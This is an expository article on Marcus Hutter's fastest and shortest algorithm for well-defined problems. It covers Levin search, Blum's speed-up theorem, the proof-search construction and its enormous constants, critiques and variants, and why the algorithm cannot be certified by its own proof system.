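# Hutter's Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems

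## The search for a fastest algorithm before Hutter

Hutter's algorithm is a general method for computing any formally specified function. It searches for programs that provably meet the specification while running the fastest one found so far. Marcus Hutter devised it at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Switzerland. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), he proved that on large inputs the method takes at most about five times as long as any other program that has a proof of correctness and a quickly computable bound on its running time. The guarantee also includes enormous additive terms.

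Hutter first stated the result in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, a technical report dated 7 December 2000, with the same time bound as the final version. The report went online as a preprint in 2001, and the extended paper appeared in the *International Journal of Foundations of Computer Science* in June 2002. The extended paper adds a review of earlier search methods and withdraws a claim that the proof system could certify the new algorithm itself, after the complexity theorist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out the difficulty. Hutter's website quotes the journal's reviewer as calling the paper "an excellent result, unexpected".

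In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. In 1973 Leonid Levin announced that, for problems whose answers are easy to check, a single algorithm is at most a constant factor slower than any other.

### Programs, proofs and well-defined problems

A universal machine is a computer, in theory a Turing machine, that can run every program. Hutter fixes such a machine, U, and treats programs and inputs as strings of zeros and ones. U(p, x) is the output when U runs program p on input x. The length l(p) is the number of bits in p, and the running time time_p(x) is the number of steps U takes to run p on x. All programs run on the same U, so none can gain speed by moving to a machine that does more in each step.

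Comparisons of speed depend on growth rates and constant factors. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, so doubling n makes it about eight times slower. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about c·n^2.81 operations for some constant c, so doubling n makes it about seven times slower. Strassen's method is therefore faster once n is large enough, whatever c is, but Hutter judged in 2002 that the schoolbook method was faster for every matrix of practical size. An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if, on large inputs, it is slower than its best competitor by at most a constant factor, even if that factor is as large as 10^42.

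A formal proof is also a string. It consists of a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of inference. A program can check a proof mechanically by going through the formulas in order and looking for the axiom or earlier lines that justify each one. According to Hutter, checking a proof of l bits takes on the order of l² steps. A machine can therefore list all proofs by generating every string of one bit, then every string of two bits, and so on, and keeping those that pass the check. Fewer than 2^(l+1) strings have at most l bits, so a proof of 100 bits appears within about the first 2.5 × 10^30 candidates. Every provable statement eventually appears in the list. If a statement has no proof, the listing continues without ever showing that none exists.

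Statements about programs can be written in this format. Hutter needs formulas for "these two programs give the same output on every input" and "this program takes n steps on this input". One finite proof can then show how a program behaves on infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

Hutter calls a problem well-defined if it is a function from inputs to solutions that has a formal specification. The specification may be a program, or a logical or mathematical description that gives no method of computation. His examples include solving a combinatorial puzzle and computing the digits of π. He writes that the theorem is no help at all for poorly specified problems. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, reads the term more narrowly and calls a problem well-defined only if its solutions have correctness proofs and provable, quickly computable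 time bounds. Hutter's theorem applies those conditions to the programs his algorithm is compared with, not to the problem itself. For example, the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is precisely specified, but Hutter lists it among the problems that lack good, easily computed time bounds. His algorithm still applies to it, with a weaker guarantee.

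### Blum's speed-up theorem

It would be natural to expect that every computable function has a fastest program, at least up to a constant factor. Blum's theorem refutes this. In the form given in 1971 by Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, it begins with any computable function r, however fast it grows. For each r there is a computable function f with the following property: for every program i that computes f, some other program j also computes f, and

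time_i(x) ≥ r(time_j(x)) for all but finitely many inputs x.

If r(n) = 2^n, the new program needs at most 1,000 steps on a large input where the old one needs 2^1000. The theorem applies to the new program too, so the speedup can be repeated without end. This means f has no fastest program, because for every program there is another that is more than five times, or even a million times, faster on large inputs.

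The proof constructs f so that short programs cannot compute it quickly. It numbers all programs and defines f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on in turn. At input n, it finds the lowest-numbered program i below n that has not been crossed off and that finishes within a time limit h(n − i), where h is a very fast-growing function. It then gives f(n) a value different from that program's output and crosses the program off. Any program that computes f must therefore exceed its time limit on all large inputs, since otherwise it would eventually be selected and f would differ from its output.

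The allowance h(n − i) shrinks as i grows, so programs further down the list are less constrained. Some of them can store a table of the finitely many values of f that the first k programs influenced, skip those k programs, and compute f within h(n − k). Raising k makes the program longer but faster. Hartmanis and Hopcroft make this argument for memory cells and then transfer the result to running time.

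The faster program exists, but no general procedure can find it. Its table must reach past the last input at which any of the first k programs drops off the list. Some of these programs never drop off, and no test identifies them in advance. In the 1975 survey *Ten Years of Speedup*, van Emde Boas compared the ideal program optimiser with a machine that mechanically proves the consistency of mathematics, and considered the two equally realistic.

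Blum's functions are artificial, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that many functions have a best program up to a fixed computable margin. The theorem does not imply that matrix multiplication, for example, lacks a fastest algorithm. But it rules out guaranteeing a fastest program for every computable function, which is why Hutter's guarantee covers only competing programs that come with proofs.

### Levin search

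Levin's result concerns search problems, in which one is given x and must find some y that stands in a required relation to x, and a fast program can test the relation. Factoring is an example, since multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. In the two-page note *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated, without giving a construction, that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of x. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalled that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract and preferred the note's other result, an early form of the theory of NP-completeness.

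*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains Levin search by starting with two programs, A and B, that both solve a problem. If it is not known which is faster on a given input, one can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin search does the same with all programs at once, which requires two changes.

The search cannot give infinitely many programs equal shares of the time, so it gives each program p the fraction 2^-l(p), where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The programs are encoded so that no program is the beginning of another, which ensures that these fractions add up to at most one. Most programs print something useless or never halt, so the search has to test every output. To factor 8,051, it runs all programs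 on that number, multiplies each pair of candidate factors they print, and halts when it finds a pair with the right product, 83 × 97.

The time bound follows in a few lines. Let p be any program that solves the problem for input x. After T steps of the whole search, p has received 2^-l(p)·T of them. The search ends at the latest when this share covers the running time of p and the check of its answer. Solving for T gives

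T ≤ 2^l(p) · (time_p(x) + checking time).

The bound holds for every successful p, so either a short, slow program or a longer, faster one may give the tightest bound. One extra bit of program length raises the bound by the same factor as doubling the running time. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (1984) therefore describes the search as trying candidates in order of program length plus the logarithm of running time.

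An ordinary computer runs one program at a time. Chedid, following Ray Solomonoff, analyses a version that works in rounds with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a round with budget t, every program p of at most log t bits runs for t·2^-l(p) steps. Each round takes at most t steps, so all rounds up to a final budget T take at most 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T. Chedid arrives at a slowdown factor of 2^(l(p)+1), which assumes that the last budget is exactly what p needs. Because budgets double, the last one can be almost twice what p needs, so the safe factor is 2^(l(p)+2).

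Suppose that a 20-bit program factors 8,051 in 900 steps and that checking the answer takes another 100. Levin search multiplies this total of 1,000 steps by at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, so it needs at most about a billion steps. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, that takes about a second instead of a microsecond. The multiplier stays the same for larger numbers, as long as the same program can factor them. But 20 bits is less than three characters of text. With a 100-bit program, the multiplier is 1.3 × 10^30, and the same 1,000-step job could take 4 × 10^16 years.

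Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity describes two variants. SIMPLE gives the first program every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on. SEARCH works in phases that favour short programs. Hutter observed that SIMPLE is at most a constant factor slower than SEARCH, because SEARCH is one of the programs that SIMPLE runs.

Levin's theorem and Blum's are compatible. If the running time includes the final check, no program is faster than Levin search on a search problem by more than a constant factor, so search problems cannot have the endless speed-up that Blum's functions have. Any program that checks the values of one of Blum's functions must therefore be slower than some of the programs that compute it.

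### The two limits of Levin search

Hutter wanted to remove the factor 2^l(p). How large it must be is partly an open question. Levin suspects that the constants need not be enormous, because human brains evolved for life in the trees and yet can prove hard theorems. He calls this a feeling, and adds that every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives firmer evidence that the factor must be large for methods that learn about a candidate program only from a score of its output. If only an exact match scores, a single program generates the target, and the paper's other conditions hold, such a method must try close to 2^l candidates in the worst case, where l is the length of the shortest solution. The bound does not cover methods that use other information about a program.

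In 1985, Solomonoff proposed shrinking the factor through experience. A system that has solved related problems can build new programs out of old parts and so describe them in fewer bits. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents that have a checker for their answers, and treats learning as a way to cut search time. The factor becomes smaller but is still a multiplier.

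The other limit is the need for a quick check. Hutter names reinforcement learning and the yes-or-no form of satisfiability as problems that do not fit Levin's scheme. In the case of satisfiability, a "yes" can come with an assignment of truth values to test, but a "no" comes with nothing comparable. Matrix multiplication is his main example. He knew of no way to verify a product in fewer than about n^2.81 operations, so Levin search could not profit from a faster multiplication algorithm even if a short program for one existed. (Randomised checks are cheaper, but they leave a small chance of accepting a wrong product.)

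Hutter's algorithm replaces the check on each answer with a proof about the program that covers all inputs. According to Hutter, this removes the multiplicative constant and the need for verification, but makes the additive constant even larger.

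## How Hutter's algorithm works and why its time bound holds

Hutter's algorithm starts from p*, a program or formal specification of the function to compute. From p* one builds a program M_p*, which takes an input x and returns p*(x). Its competitors are all programs p that meet two conditions. A fixed formal system must prove that p gives the same output as p* on every input. It must also prove that some computable function t_p(x), the time bound, is at least the running time of p on every x. Hutter's Theorem 1 is that for every such p and every x,

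time of M_p* on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The constants c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x. Building M_p* does not require knowing p, its time bound or the proofs. The inequality holds for all competing programs at once, so a simple, slow program may give the tightest bound on short inputs and a complicated, fast one on long inputs.

Hutter's algorithm uses time bounds to avoid the large factor of Levin search. Without them, there would be no way to tell which correct program is fastest on x, and running all of them side by side would again slow each program p by a factor of 2^l(p). The algorithm instead computes all the time bounds side by side and runs only the program with the lowest one. The exponential factor then multiplies the time it takes to compute a bound, which is often a simple formula such as n², but not the running time of the program.

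### Three processes in parallel

M_p* runs three processes, A, B and C, which receive 10%, 10% and 80% of the computing time. They share an initially empty list L of pairs (program, time bound). They also share t_fast, the lowest bound computed so far, and p_fast, the program it belongs to. At the start, t_fast is infinite and p_fast is p*.

Process A goes through all proofs in order of length and looks at the last line of each. It adds the pair (p, t) to L whenever that line has the form

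for all y: u(p, y) = u(p*, y) and u(t, y) ≥ tm(p, y).

Here u(p, y) is the formal system's expression for the output of program p on input y, and tm(p, y) is its expression for the number of steps p takes. Almost all proofs end in an unrelated statement, and A skips them. The same program can enter the list several times, for example first with a loose bound that has a short proof and later with a tighter one. None of this depends on the input x.

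Process B computes the bounds in L for the input x. It runs all the computations at once, because the list keeps growing and some bounds take very long to compute. Each pair (p, t) gets the fraction 2^-(l(p)+l(t)) of B's time. As in Levin search, the encoding ensures that these fractions sum to at most one. The fraction has to depend on the length of p as well as that of t, since many programs can have the same bound. When a computation ends with a value below t_fast, B sets t_fast to that value and records the corresponding program p.

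Process C produces the answer. It runs p_fast on x for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting each time. It checks which program is currently p_fast before each run and does not switch during the run. If the program halts in fewer steps than the run allows, C prints the output and stops all three processes.

The doubling is a compromise between staying with the first program C receives, which could be extremely slow, and switching at every small improvement, which could waste many unfinished runs. With doubling, all earlier runs together take fewer steps than the current run allows.

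Every program that C runs is either p* or provably equivalent to it, so the output is correct as long as the formal system proves only true statements. If p* is a specification that gives no method of computation, C has nothing to run until B supplies a program.

### Deriving the bound

For any competitor p with time bound t_p, let l be the length of the shortest proof that puts this pair on the list. A has fewer than 2^(l+1) candidates to check, and each check takes on the order of l² steps. Since A gets a tenth of the time, the pair is on the list after at most 10·2^(l+1)·O(l²) steps of the whole algorithm. B then needs at most 10·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) times as long as it takes to compute t_p(x) alone. T_B, the time at which B has computed t_p(x), is therefore at most the sum of these two times.

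From time T_B onwards, t_fast is at most t_p(x) and never increases. If C is in a run of k steps at time T_B, it has already spent k − 1 steps on shorter runs, so k is at most about 0.8·T_B.

If t_fast is below 2k, the next run is long enough for p_fast to finish. By the end of that run, C has taken fewer than 4k steps, so the whole algorithm has taken at most about 4·T_B.

If t_fast is 2k or more, C keeps doubling the length of its runs until one is longer than t_fast. That run has at most 2·t_fast steps, and all the runs including it total less than 4·t_fast steps. Because C gets 80% of the time, the whole algorithm takes less than 4·t_fast/0.8 = 5·t_fast, which is at most 5·t_p(x).

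The running time is therefore at most the larger of 4·T_B and 5·t_p(x). Hutter replaces the larger of the two by their sum and inserts the limit on T_B, which gives the theorem with

c_p = 40·2^(l+1)·O(l²) as the additive constant and 40·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) as the multiplier d_p.

Suppose that B has computed a bound of t_p(x) = 1,024 early on. A run of 1,024 steps may fall just short, because C requires the program to halt in fewer steps than the run allows, so C then needs a run of 2,048 steps. By the end of that run, C has used 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 steps, and the whole algorithm has used about 5,119, just under five times 1,024.

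This count is an overestimate, because a program with a bound of 1,024 halts no later than halfway through the last run. If C stops as soon as the program halts, it has used 2,047 + 1,024 = 3,071 steps, and the total is about 3,839. The same reasoning lowers the factor in the theorem from 5 to 3.75 without changing the algorithm.

The proof assumes that the machine can simulate a program, stop it at any point and divide its time between processes without losing speed. If simulating one step took even slightly longer as a computation grew, the slowdown would no longer be a constant factor. Hutter argues that the universal machine U can be designed to meet this requirement. A machine that cannot work in parallel can carry out all the operations for a limited time, then start again, doubling the time limit on each restart. By his estimate, this slows A and B by a factor of at most 4 and does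 not affect C. He expects the theorem to hold for pointer machines and Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machines too, which are models of computation whose memory is a network of linked cells instead of a tape.

### The size of the constants

If p and t_p together take 100 bits, less than 13 characters of text, d_p is about 5 × 10^31. If the proof has 1,000 bits and the constant hidden in the O is 1, c_p is about 10^309.

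Suppose such a program has the time bound n² on inputs of n bits, and computing the bound takes n steps, mainly to measure the input. The theorem then limits the running time to 5n² + 5 × 10^31·n + 10^309. The first term exceeds the second when n is above 10^31, and the third only when n is above 10^154. No physical computer will receive an input that long. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Jürgen Schmidhuber remarked that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe, and classed both Hutter's algorithm and Levin search as academic exercises in this respect. Under the same assumption about the hidden constant, c_p exceeds 2^500 when the proof is longer than about 475 bits, or 60 characters.

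On inputs of ordinary size, the guarantee about faster programs has no effect, because process A will not have found any useful proof by the time C finishes. C therefore runs p* from start to end. If p* is a program, M_p* behaves like p* slowed down by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.75.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Since A does not depend on x, it need not start again for each input. Hutter proposes that A keep its place in the list of proofs and continue from there on the next call. c_p then counts only once across all inputs. B still has to compute the bounds for every new input, so the term with d_p remains. The same idea lets the algorithm speed up programs that read a continuing stream of input and write a stream of output. A continues without restarting, while B restarts after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps to take account of new input. Hutter finds the same bound for this case with a slightly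 larger d_p.

Hutter also noted in 2002 that giving C a larger share of the time lowers the factor from 5 to 4 + ε, for any positive ε, but makes c_p and d_p grow in proportion to 1/ε. For example, with 98% of the time for C and 1% each for A and B, the factor is about 4.08 and both constants are ten times as large. He wrote that he could not reduce the factor further.

Hutter soon reduced the factor from 5 to 1 + ε, according to Schmidhuber, who cites a personal communication from Hutter in 2002. Hutter's own summary of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives the same figure, although his later course slides of the same title still present the version with 5.

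Changing C's schedule can reduce the factor on t_p(x) to 1 + ε. C can keep running one program, counting down the steps that remain under its proved bound, instead of restarting at every power of two. It switches only if B finds a program whose entire bound is smaller than the remaining count, so each switch brings the guaranteed finish closer. After T_B, C needs at most t_p(x) further steps, so the total time is at most T_B + t_p(x)/0.8. With the original 10-10-80 division, the factor is 1.25, and the 40 in both constants becomes 10. Giving C a larger share brings the factor arbitrarily close to 1, but again makes the constants larger. In the example with a bound of 1,024, the program takes 1,280 steps of total time once B has computed the bound.

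None of this reduces the exponential terms. Hutter's most speculative suggestion for reducing them was to use holographic proofs, a format that László Babai and colleagues described in 1991. A proof in this format contains so much redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading a few randomly chosen places. Hutter wrote that the exponentially faster checks would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms, but the formulas do not support this. Checking accounts only for the factor l² in c_p, while the factor 2^(l+1) comes from the number of candidates. Even if every check took a single step, a 1,000-bit proof would give a c_p of about 10^303. The constant d_p does not include any checking time.

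Better theorem provers are more promising because they avoid going through all the candidates. Hutter suggested them in 2002 and thought they might make the algorithm more practical, possibly for restricted classes of problems. Current provers based on language models propose a step from the current state of an unfinished proof, and a separate program checks it, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes for the proof assistant Lean. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents search for a faster version of an existing program together with a machine-checked proof that the two are equivalent. They succeed on both single functions and applications. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents a system that proves the correctness of compiler transformations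 that the leading conventional tool cannot handle in practice.

This is close to the work of process A, which also needs a proof of the time bound. But no such prover is certain to find every proof, and Theorem 1 requires that certainty. A can keep the guarantee by splitting its time equally between the prover and the blind listing, which at most doubles c_p. If the prover finds the right proof after a billion steps, the additive term falls to about 80 billion steps.

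The d_p term would then be the larger obstacle, but it can be reduced too. B could give the i-th pair on the list 1/(i(i+1)) of its time, since these fractions also add up to one. For the hundredth pair, d_p would be about 400,000 instead of 5 × 10^31. This change helps only if the list is short, as it would be with a prover that searches specifically for fast programs.

### Chedid's variant

Chedid proposed a modified Levin search that is supposed to have no additive constant. Like Levin search, it runs in rounds with doubling budgets t. In each round, it writes down the first t·2^-l characters of every proof of length l, for l up to log t bits. If these characters end in a line of the kind process A looks for, the search computes the time bound, taking at most t·2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)) steps. At the end of the round, it takes the program with the lowest bound and runs it for t steps. Chedid concludes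 that the total time is at most O(l²)·t_p(x), where l is the length of the proof that yielded the program.

The derivation assumes that the search stops in a round whose budget T is at most t_p(x). But the search reaches the end of an l-bit proof only when T·2^-l is at least l, so T must be at least l·2^l. For a 1,000-bit proof, that is about 10^304. If p takes at most a million steps on some input and the hidden constant is 1, Chedid's formula gives a bound of 10^12 steps, yet the search cannot run p until its budget reaches about 10^304. Only a different program with a much shorter proof could answer sooner. The assumption T ≤ t_p(x) leaves out the time needed to find the proof, which c_p measures in Hutter's theorem. It also leaves out the time needed to compute the bound t_p(x), which requires a budget of at least 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) times the number of steps in that computation.

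The factor O(l²) is also too low. Chedid allows for up to 2t proofs in a round with budget t, but calculates the time to check each one as if it were as short as the useful proof. Most are close to log t bits long. At their actual lengths, checking them takes on the order of t·(log t)² steps, so by this count the slowdown grows with the running time instead of staying constant. Hutter's algorithm avoids this growth because its proof search never takes more than a tenth of the total time.

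## What the demand for proof gains and what it excludes

Blum's theorem that some functions have no fastest program also applies to Hutter's algorithm. Let p* be a program for a function that has an exponential speed-up under Blum's theorem. M_p* computes the same function, so some program q is exponentially faster than M_p* on large inputs. This is consistent with Hutter's theorem only if q lacks one of the proofs the theorem requires.

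The missing proof must be the proof of correctness, because every program has a provable time bound. A program that runs q and counts its steps gives such a bound, and Hutter assumes that counting the steps takes no longer than running q. The theorem then becomes

time of M_p* on x ≤ (5 + d_q)·time_q(x) + c_q.

If the system could prove q equivalent to p*, M_p* would therefore be at most a constant factor slower than q on large inputs, not exponentially slower. If a program beats M_p* by more than a constant factor, the system cannot prove that program correct. In Blum's construction, the system cannot prove that the stored table covers every input it needs to.

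"Provable" means that a proof exists in the chosen system, whether or not anyone has found it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of primes, is true. If the system contains a proof that the test is always right, process A will find it. Without such a proof, the test does not count as a competitor, even if it never gives a wrong answer.

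### Matrix multiplication

In Hutter's own example, p* is the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices. Strassen's 1969 method meets both conditions. It divides each matrix into four blocks, finds the product with seven block multiplications instead of eight, and uses the same method for each of the seven. Its running time therefore grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. One can prove the method correct by multiplying out a single identity and using induction on matrix size. Computing the bound c·n^2.81 takes on the order of log² n steps, so M_p* needs at most 5c·n^2.81 steps plus lower-order terms.

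Hutter then writes that if there is an unknown method that takes d·n² log n steps, M_p* is guaranteed to take at most five times as long, apart from a constant. He does not repeat in this passage that the method must also have a proof.

The best known exponent is now 9/4. OpenAI lowered the record from about 2.3712 to below 2.258 in September 2026, and in October it proved that exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 can be achieved. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave explicit algorithms that take on the order of n^(9/4+γ) operations for every γ above zero. They follow Strassen's pattern but use a much larger identity, which multiplies v × v blocks using r products, where log_v r is close to 9/4. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's method. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because the hidden constants are enormous.

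Hutter's algorithm, built from the schoolbook method in 2002, already had this exponent. Each of Pass's algorithms has a proof and a simple time bound, so the theorem applies to all of them. The theorem would apply even without Pass's construction, because OpenAI's original proof showed that suitable identities exist, though it didn't give any explicitly, and any such identity can be proved by multiplying it out.

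No arithmetic method can multiply matrices in n² log n operations. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the result holds over every field and covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide the matrix entries. Programs on Hutter's machine U can also work on the individual bits of the entries, so the result does not directly cover all such programs.

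Hutter's theorem provided no clue to the number 9/4, because it limits the running time of M_p* in terms of its competitors without specifying how fast the best competitor is. Silva classifies both this theorem and Levin's result as upper bounds only. Showing that a problem is hard requires proving that every method is slow, and OpenAI's proof of this for matrix multiplication took 111 pages.

### Programs without a quick time bound

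Exact programs for the travelling salesman problem often work by ruling out whole groups of round trips that cannot beat the best one found so far. Proving such a program correct is not difficult, but its running time is hard to predict without running it, because it depends on how many trips the program can rule out on a particular map. Simple worst-case formulas exist, but they can give times far above the actual running time.

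Hutter's remedy is to use the running time itself as the bound, as in the argument about Blum's functions. This weakens the guarantee from a factor of 5 to a factor of 5 + d_p. The factor grows because process B has to run the whole program on a tiny share of the time to find out how long it takes, and process C then runs it again.

The factor d_p is even larger than Levin's. The obvious step-counting program contains the text of p, so l(t_p) is at least about as large as l(p), and d_p is at least about 40·2^(2·l(p)). For a 100-bit program, d_p is at least about 6 × 10^61, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for Levin search. A small change to B would remove most of the difference. B could give each step count a share that depends only on l(p), and print the output of p as soon as the count is complete.

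Hutter's algorithm still has an advantage over Levin search here, because no quick way is known to check that a proposed trip is the shortest.

The theorem also requires every competitor to give the same output as p*. If a map has two shortest round trips and p* returns one of them, a program that returns the other is not equivalent to p*, although it solves the problem equally well. The specification therefore has to include a rule for breaking ties, or require only the length of the trip.

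### Fortnow's objection

In *Universal Search* (2003), a post on his blog *Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed to a different gap. Factoring may have a good heuristic with no proof of correctness or no provable running time. He wrote that Hutter's algorithm would miss it, while Levin search, which only checks answers, would find it. The concern is realistic because the usual running-time estimates for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring very large numbers, rest on unproved assumptions.

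The objection is correct for the factor of 5, because a heuristic whose running time nobody can bound closely cannot benefit from that guarantee. But the weaker guarantee, with the factor 5 + d_p, does cover such a heuristic after a small change to the program.

Suppose that p* finds the prime factors of a number by trial division and lists them in ascending order. A program w can alternate between steps of a factoring heuristic and steps of p*. Whenever the heuristic produces a list, w checks that the product of the factors equals the input and that each factor is prime. A fast primality test with a full proof has existed since 2002. w prints the first list that passes, or the output of p* if that comes first. The system can prove w correct without proving anything about the heuristic. The running time of w serves as its own time bound, so M_p* is at most a constant factor slower than w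 on large inputs.

Levin search for factoring has such a proof too. It checks every answer, and it always finds a correct one eventually because trial division is among the programs it runs. Levin search is therefore one of the programs M_p* is compared against, so M_p* can be slower than it by at most a constant factor on large inputs, though the constants involved are enormous.

The demand for proof excludes more when a program cannot be proved correct and its answers cannot be checked quickly. As an extreme example, let p*(x) be 1 if x is a proof of a contradiction in the formal system, and 0 otherwise. If the system is consistent, p* always returns 0, and the program "print 0" computes the same function almost instantly. But proving the two programs equivalent would prove the system consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes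 basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this equivalence either. "Print 0" is therefore not a competitor in Hutter's theorem, although anyone who trusts the system should accept it as correct.

### What "shortest" means

Hutter's title describes the algorithm as the shortest as well as the fastest. The usual measure of the shortest description is Kolmogorov complexity: K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. Hutter needs a similar measure for functions, and first defines

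K'(f) = the smallest l(p) such that U(p, x) = f(x) for all x.

A computer can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and lowering its estimate whenever a shorter program prints x. This does not work for K'(f), because no finite number of runs can show that a program agrees with f on every input. Ruling programs out is no easier, since a program that has not yet produced an answer may still produce one later. Hutter notes that no algorithm converges to K'(f), even if it starts with a program for f.

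He therefore counts only programs with a proof of equivalence:

K''(p*) = the smallest l(p) such that a proof exists that p and p* give the same output on every input.

A computer can approximate this number from above by listing all proofs and lowering its estimate whenever it finds a proof that a shorter program is equivalent to p*. The estimate equals K''(p*) after finitely many steps, but no general method can determine when it has reached that value. For example, if p* ignores its input and prints a fixed string x, K''(p*) equals K(x) up to a constant, and K(x) is uncomputable.

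Hutter also considered the Kolmogorov complexity of the text of p*, but this measure includes code that has no effect. Adding a million random bits that p* never reads raises K(p*) by about a million, but K''(p*) stays the same as long as the system can prove that the bits are irrelevant. K'' can still be larger than K'. For the program that looks for contradictions, K' is no more than the length of "print 0", while K'' may be close to the length of a proof checker.

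Theorem 2 in Hutter's paper combines length and speed. For every p*, there is an equivalent program p̃ with two properties:

- Its length is at most K''(p*) + O(1).
- It satisfies the time bound of Theorem 1 for every competitor of M_p*.

To prove this, let p' be the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p*. Then p̃ is M_p', Hutter's algorithm built from p' instead of p*. It consists of p' and the instructions for processes A, B and C, including the axioms. These instructions are the same for every problem, so they add only a constant to the length. The competitors stay the same because a proof that p is equivalent to p* can be combined with a proof that p* is equivalent to p' to prove that p is equivalent to p'.

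Hutter writes that the constants in the time bound are "slightly" different, and the quotation marks are his. The difference can be huge, because the combined proof is longer than the original and each additional bit doubles the formula for c_p. If the proof that p* and p' are equivalent adds 100 bits, c_p becomes about 10^30 times as large. The formula for d_p does not change, because it does not involve the proof's length.

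"Fastest and shortest" thus has a limited meaning. The program p̃ is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p*. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as any program that has the required proofs and a quickly computable time bound. The theorem does not rule out a longer program that is five times faster on every large input, and the number of steps saved would then grow without limit. It therefore does not support Hutter's statement that a longer program "saves at most a finite number of computation steps".

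The result still contrasts with Blum's functions, for which faster programs have to be longer. Here a short program can match the speed of long ones because it finds them while it runs. For matrix multiplication, p' is no longer than a few nested loops, and p̃ reaches the exponent 9/4 without storing any of the large identities behind Pass's algorithms. Finding the information missing from its text takes extra time, which is mainly included in c_p. Another limitation is that no general method can identify p', so although anyone can write down M_p* once p* is given, p̃ is in general only known to exist.

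### Why the system cannot certify the algorithm

Van Emde Boas observed that the formal system can prove neither M_p* nor p̃ equivalent to p*, which led Hutter to withdraw his earlier claim. If the system contained a contradiction, it could prove every statement, including that a program with wrong outputs is equivalent to p* and halts after one step. Process A would add such programs to its list, and process B would select among them because of their low bounds. On inputs that take p* a long time, process C would run one of them and could print a wrong answer.

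A proof that M_p* is always correct has to exclude this possibility. Hutter concludes that such a proof would show the system to be consistent, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In his paper he gives what he calls a meta-proof, in which he reasons about the formal system from outside and assumes that what it proves is true.

Very simple problems are exceptions. If p* halts within 100 steps on every input, M_p* finishes before process A has found any useful proof. The system can then prove M_p* correct by checking the finitely many cases. The obstacle arises when p* can run long enough for the proof search to affect the output.

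If p* is a program that always halts, M_p* gives correct answers as long as the proof system is consistent. Suppose the system proves p equivalent to p*, but the two programs print different outputs on some input. The system can also prove that the outputs differ by writing out both computations step by step, so it is inconsistent. The same argument applies if p runs longer than its computed bound. If p* is a specification that gives no method of computation, this argument fails, and correctness requires that what the system proves about p* be true.

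The output is therefore only as reliable as the axioms and the proof checker. The same is true of other machine-checked results. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, two independent checkers accepted OpenAI's formal proof of the exponent 9/4, which relies only on the three standard axioms of the Lean proof assistant. Hutter's algorithm is particularly sensitive to errors in either the axioms or the checker because it always selects the program with the lowest bound, so a single false proof of a very low bound would outweigh any number of correct proofs of higher ones.

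Since the system cannot prove M_p* equivalent to p*, process A never adds M_p* to its list. In his abstract, Hutter describes the most efficient program as "among the shortest programs provably computing" the function. Strictly speaking, p̃ is close to those programs in length but is not one of them, except in simple cases.

Applying the construction to its own result also gains no more speed. If M_p* replaces p*, the new algorithm searches for programs that are provably equivalent to M_p*. None of the programs provably equivalent to p* qualifies, because a proof that one of them is equivalent to M_p* would make M_p* provably equivalent to p*, which it is not.

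A stronger system can certify M_p*. If p* provably always halts, adding an axiom that the original system is consistent is enough to make both M_p* and the program "print 0" from the earlier example competitors. But the stronger system cannot certify the version of Hutter's algorithm that uses it, and each added axiom is another assumption on which the answers depend.

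## AIXItl, the Gödel machine and the theory of idealized agents

Hutter's algorithm grew out of his work on agents. In March 2000 he introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in an unknown environment. The same report described AIXItl, a computable variant that already searched through proofs to decide which programs to run. In a bibliography of his own work included in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) writes that the general fastest algorithm "arose from" AIXItl.

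### AIXI

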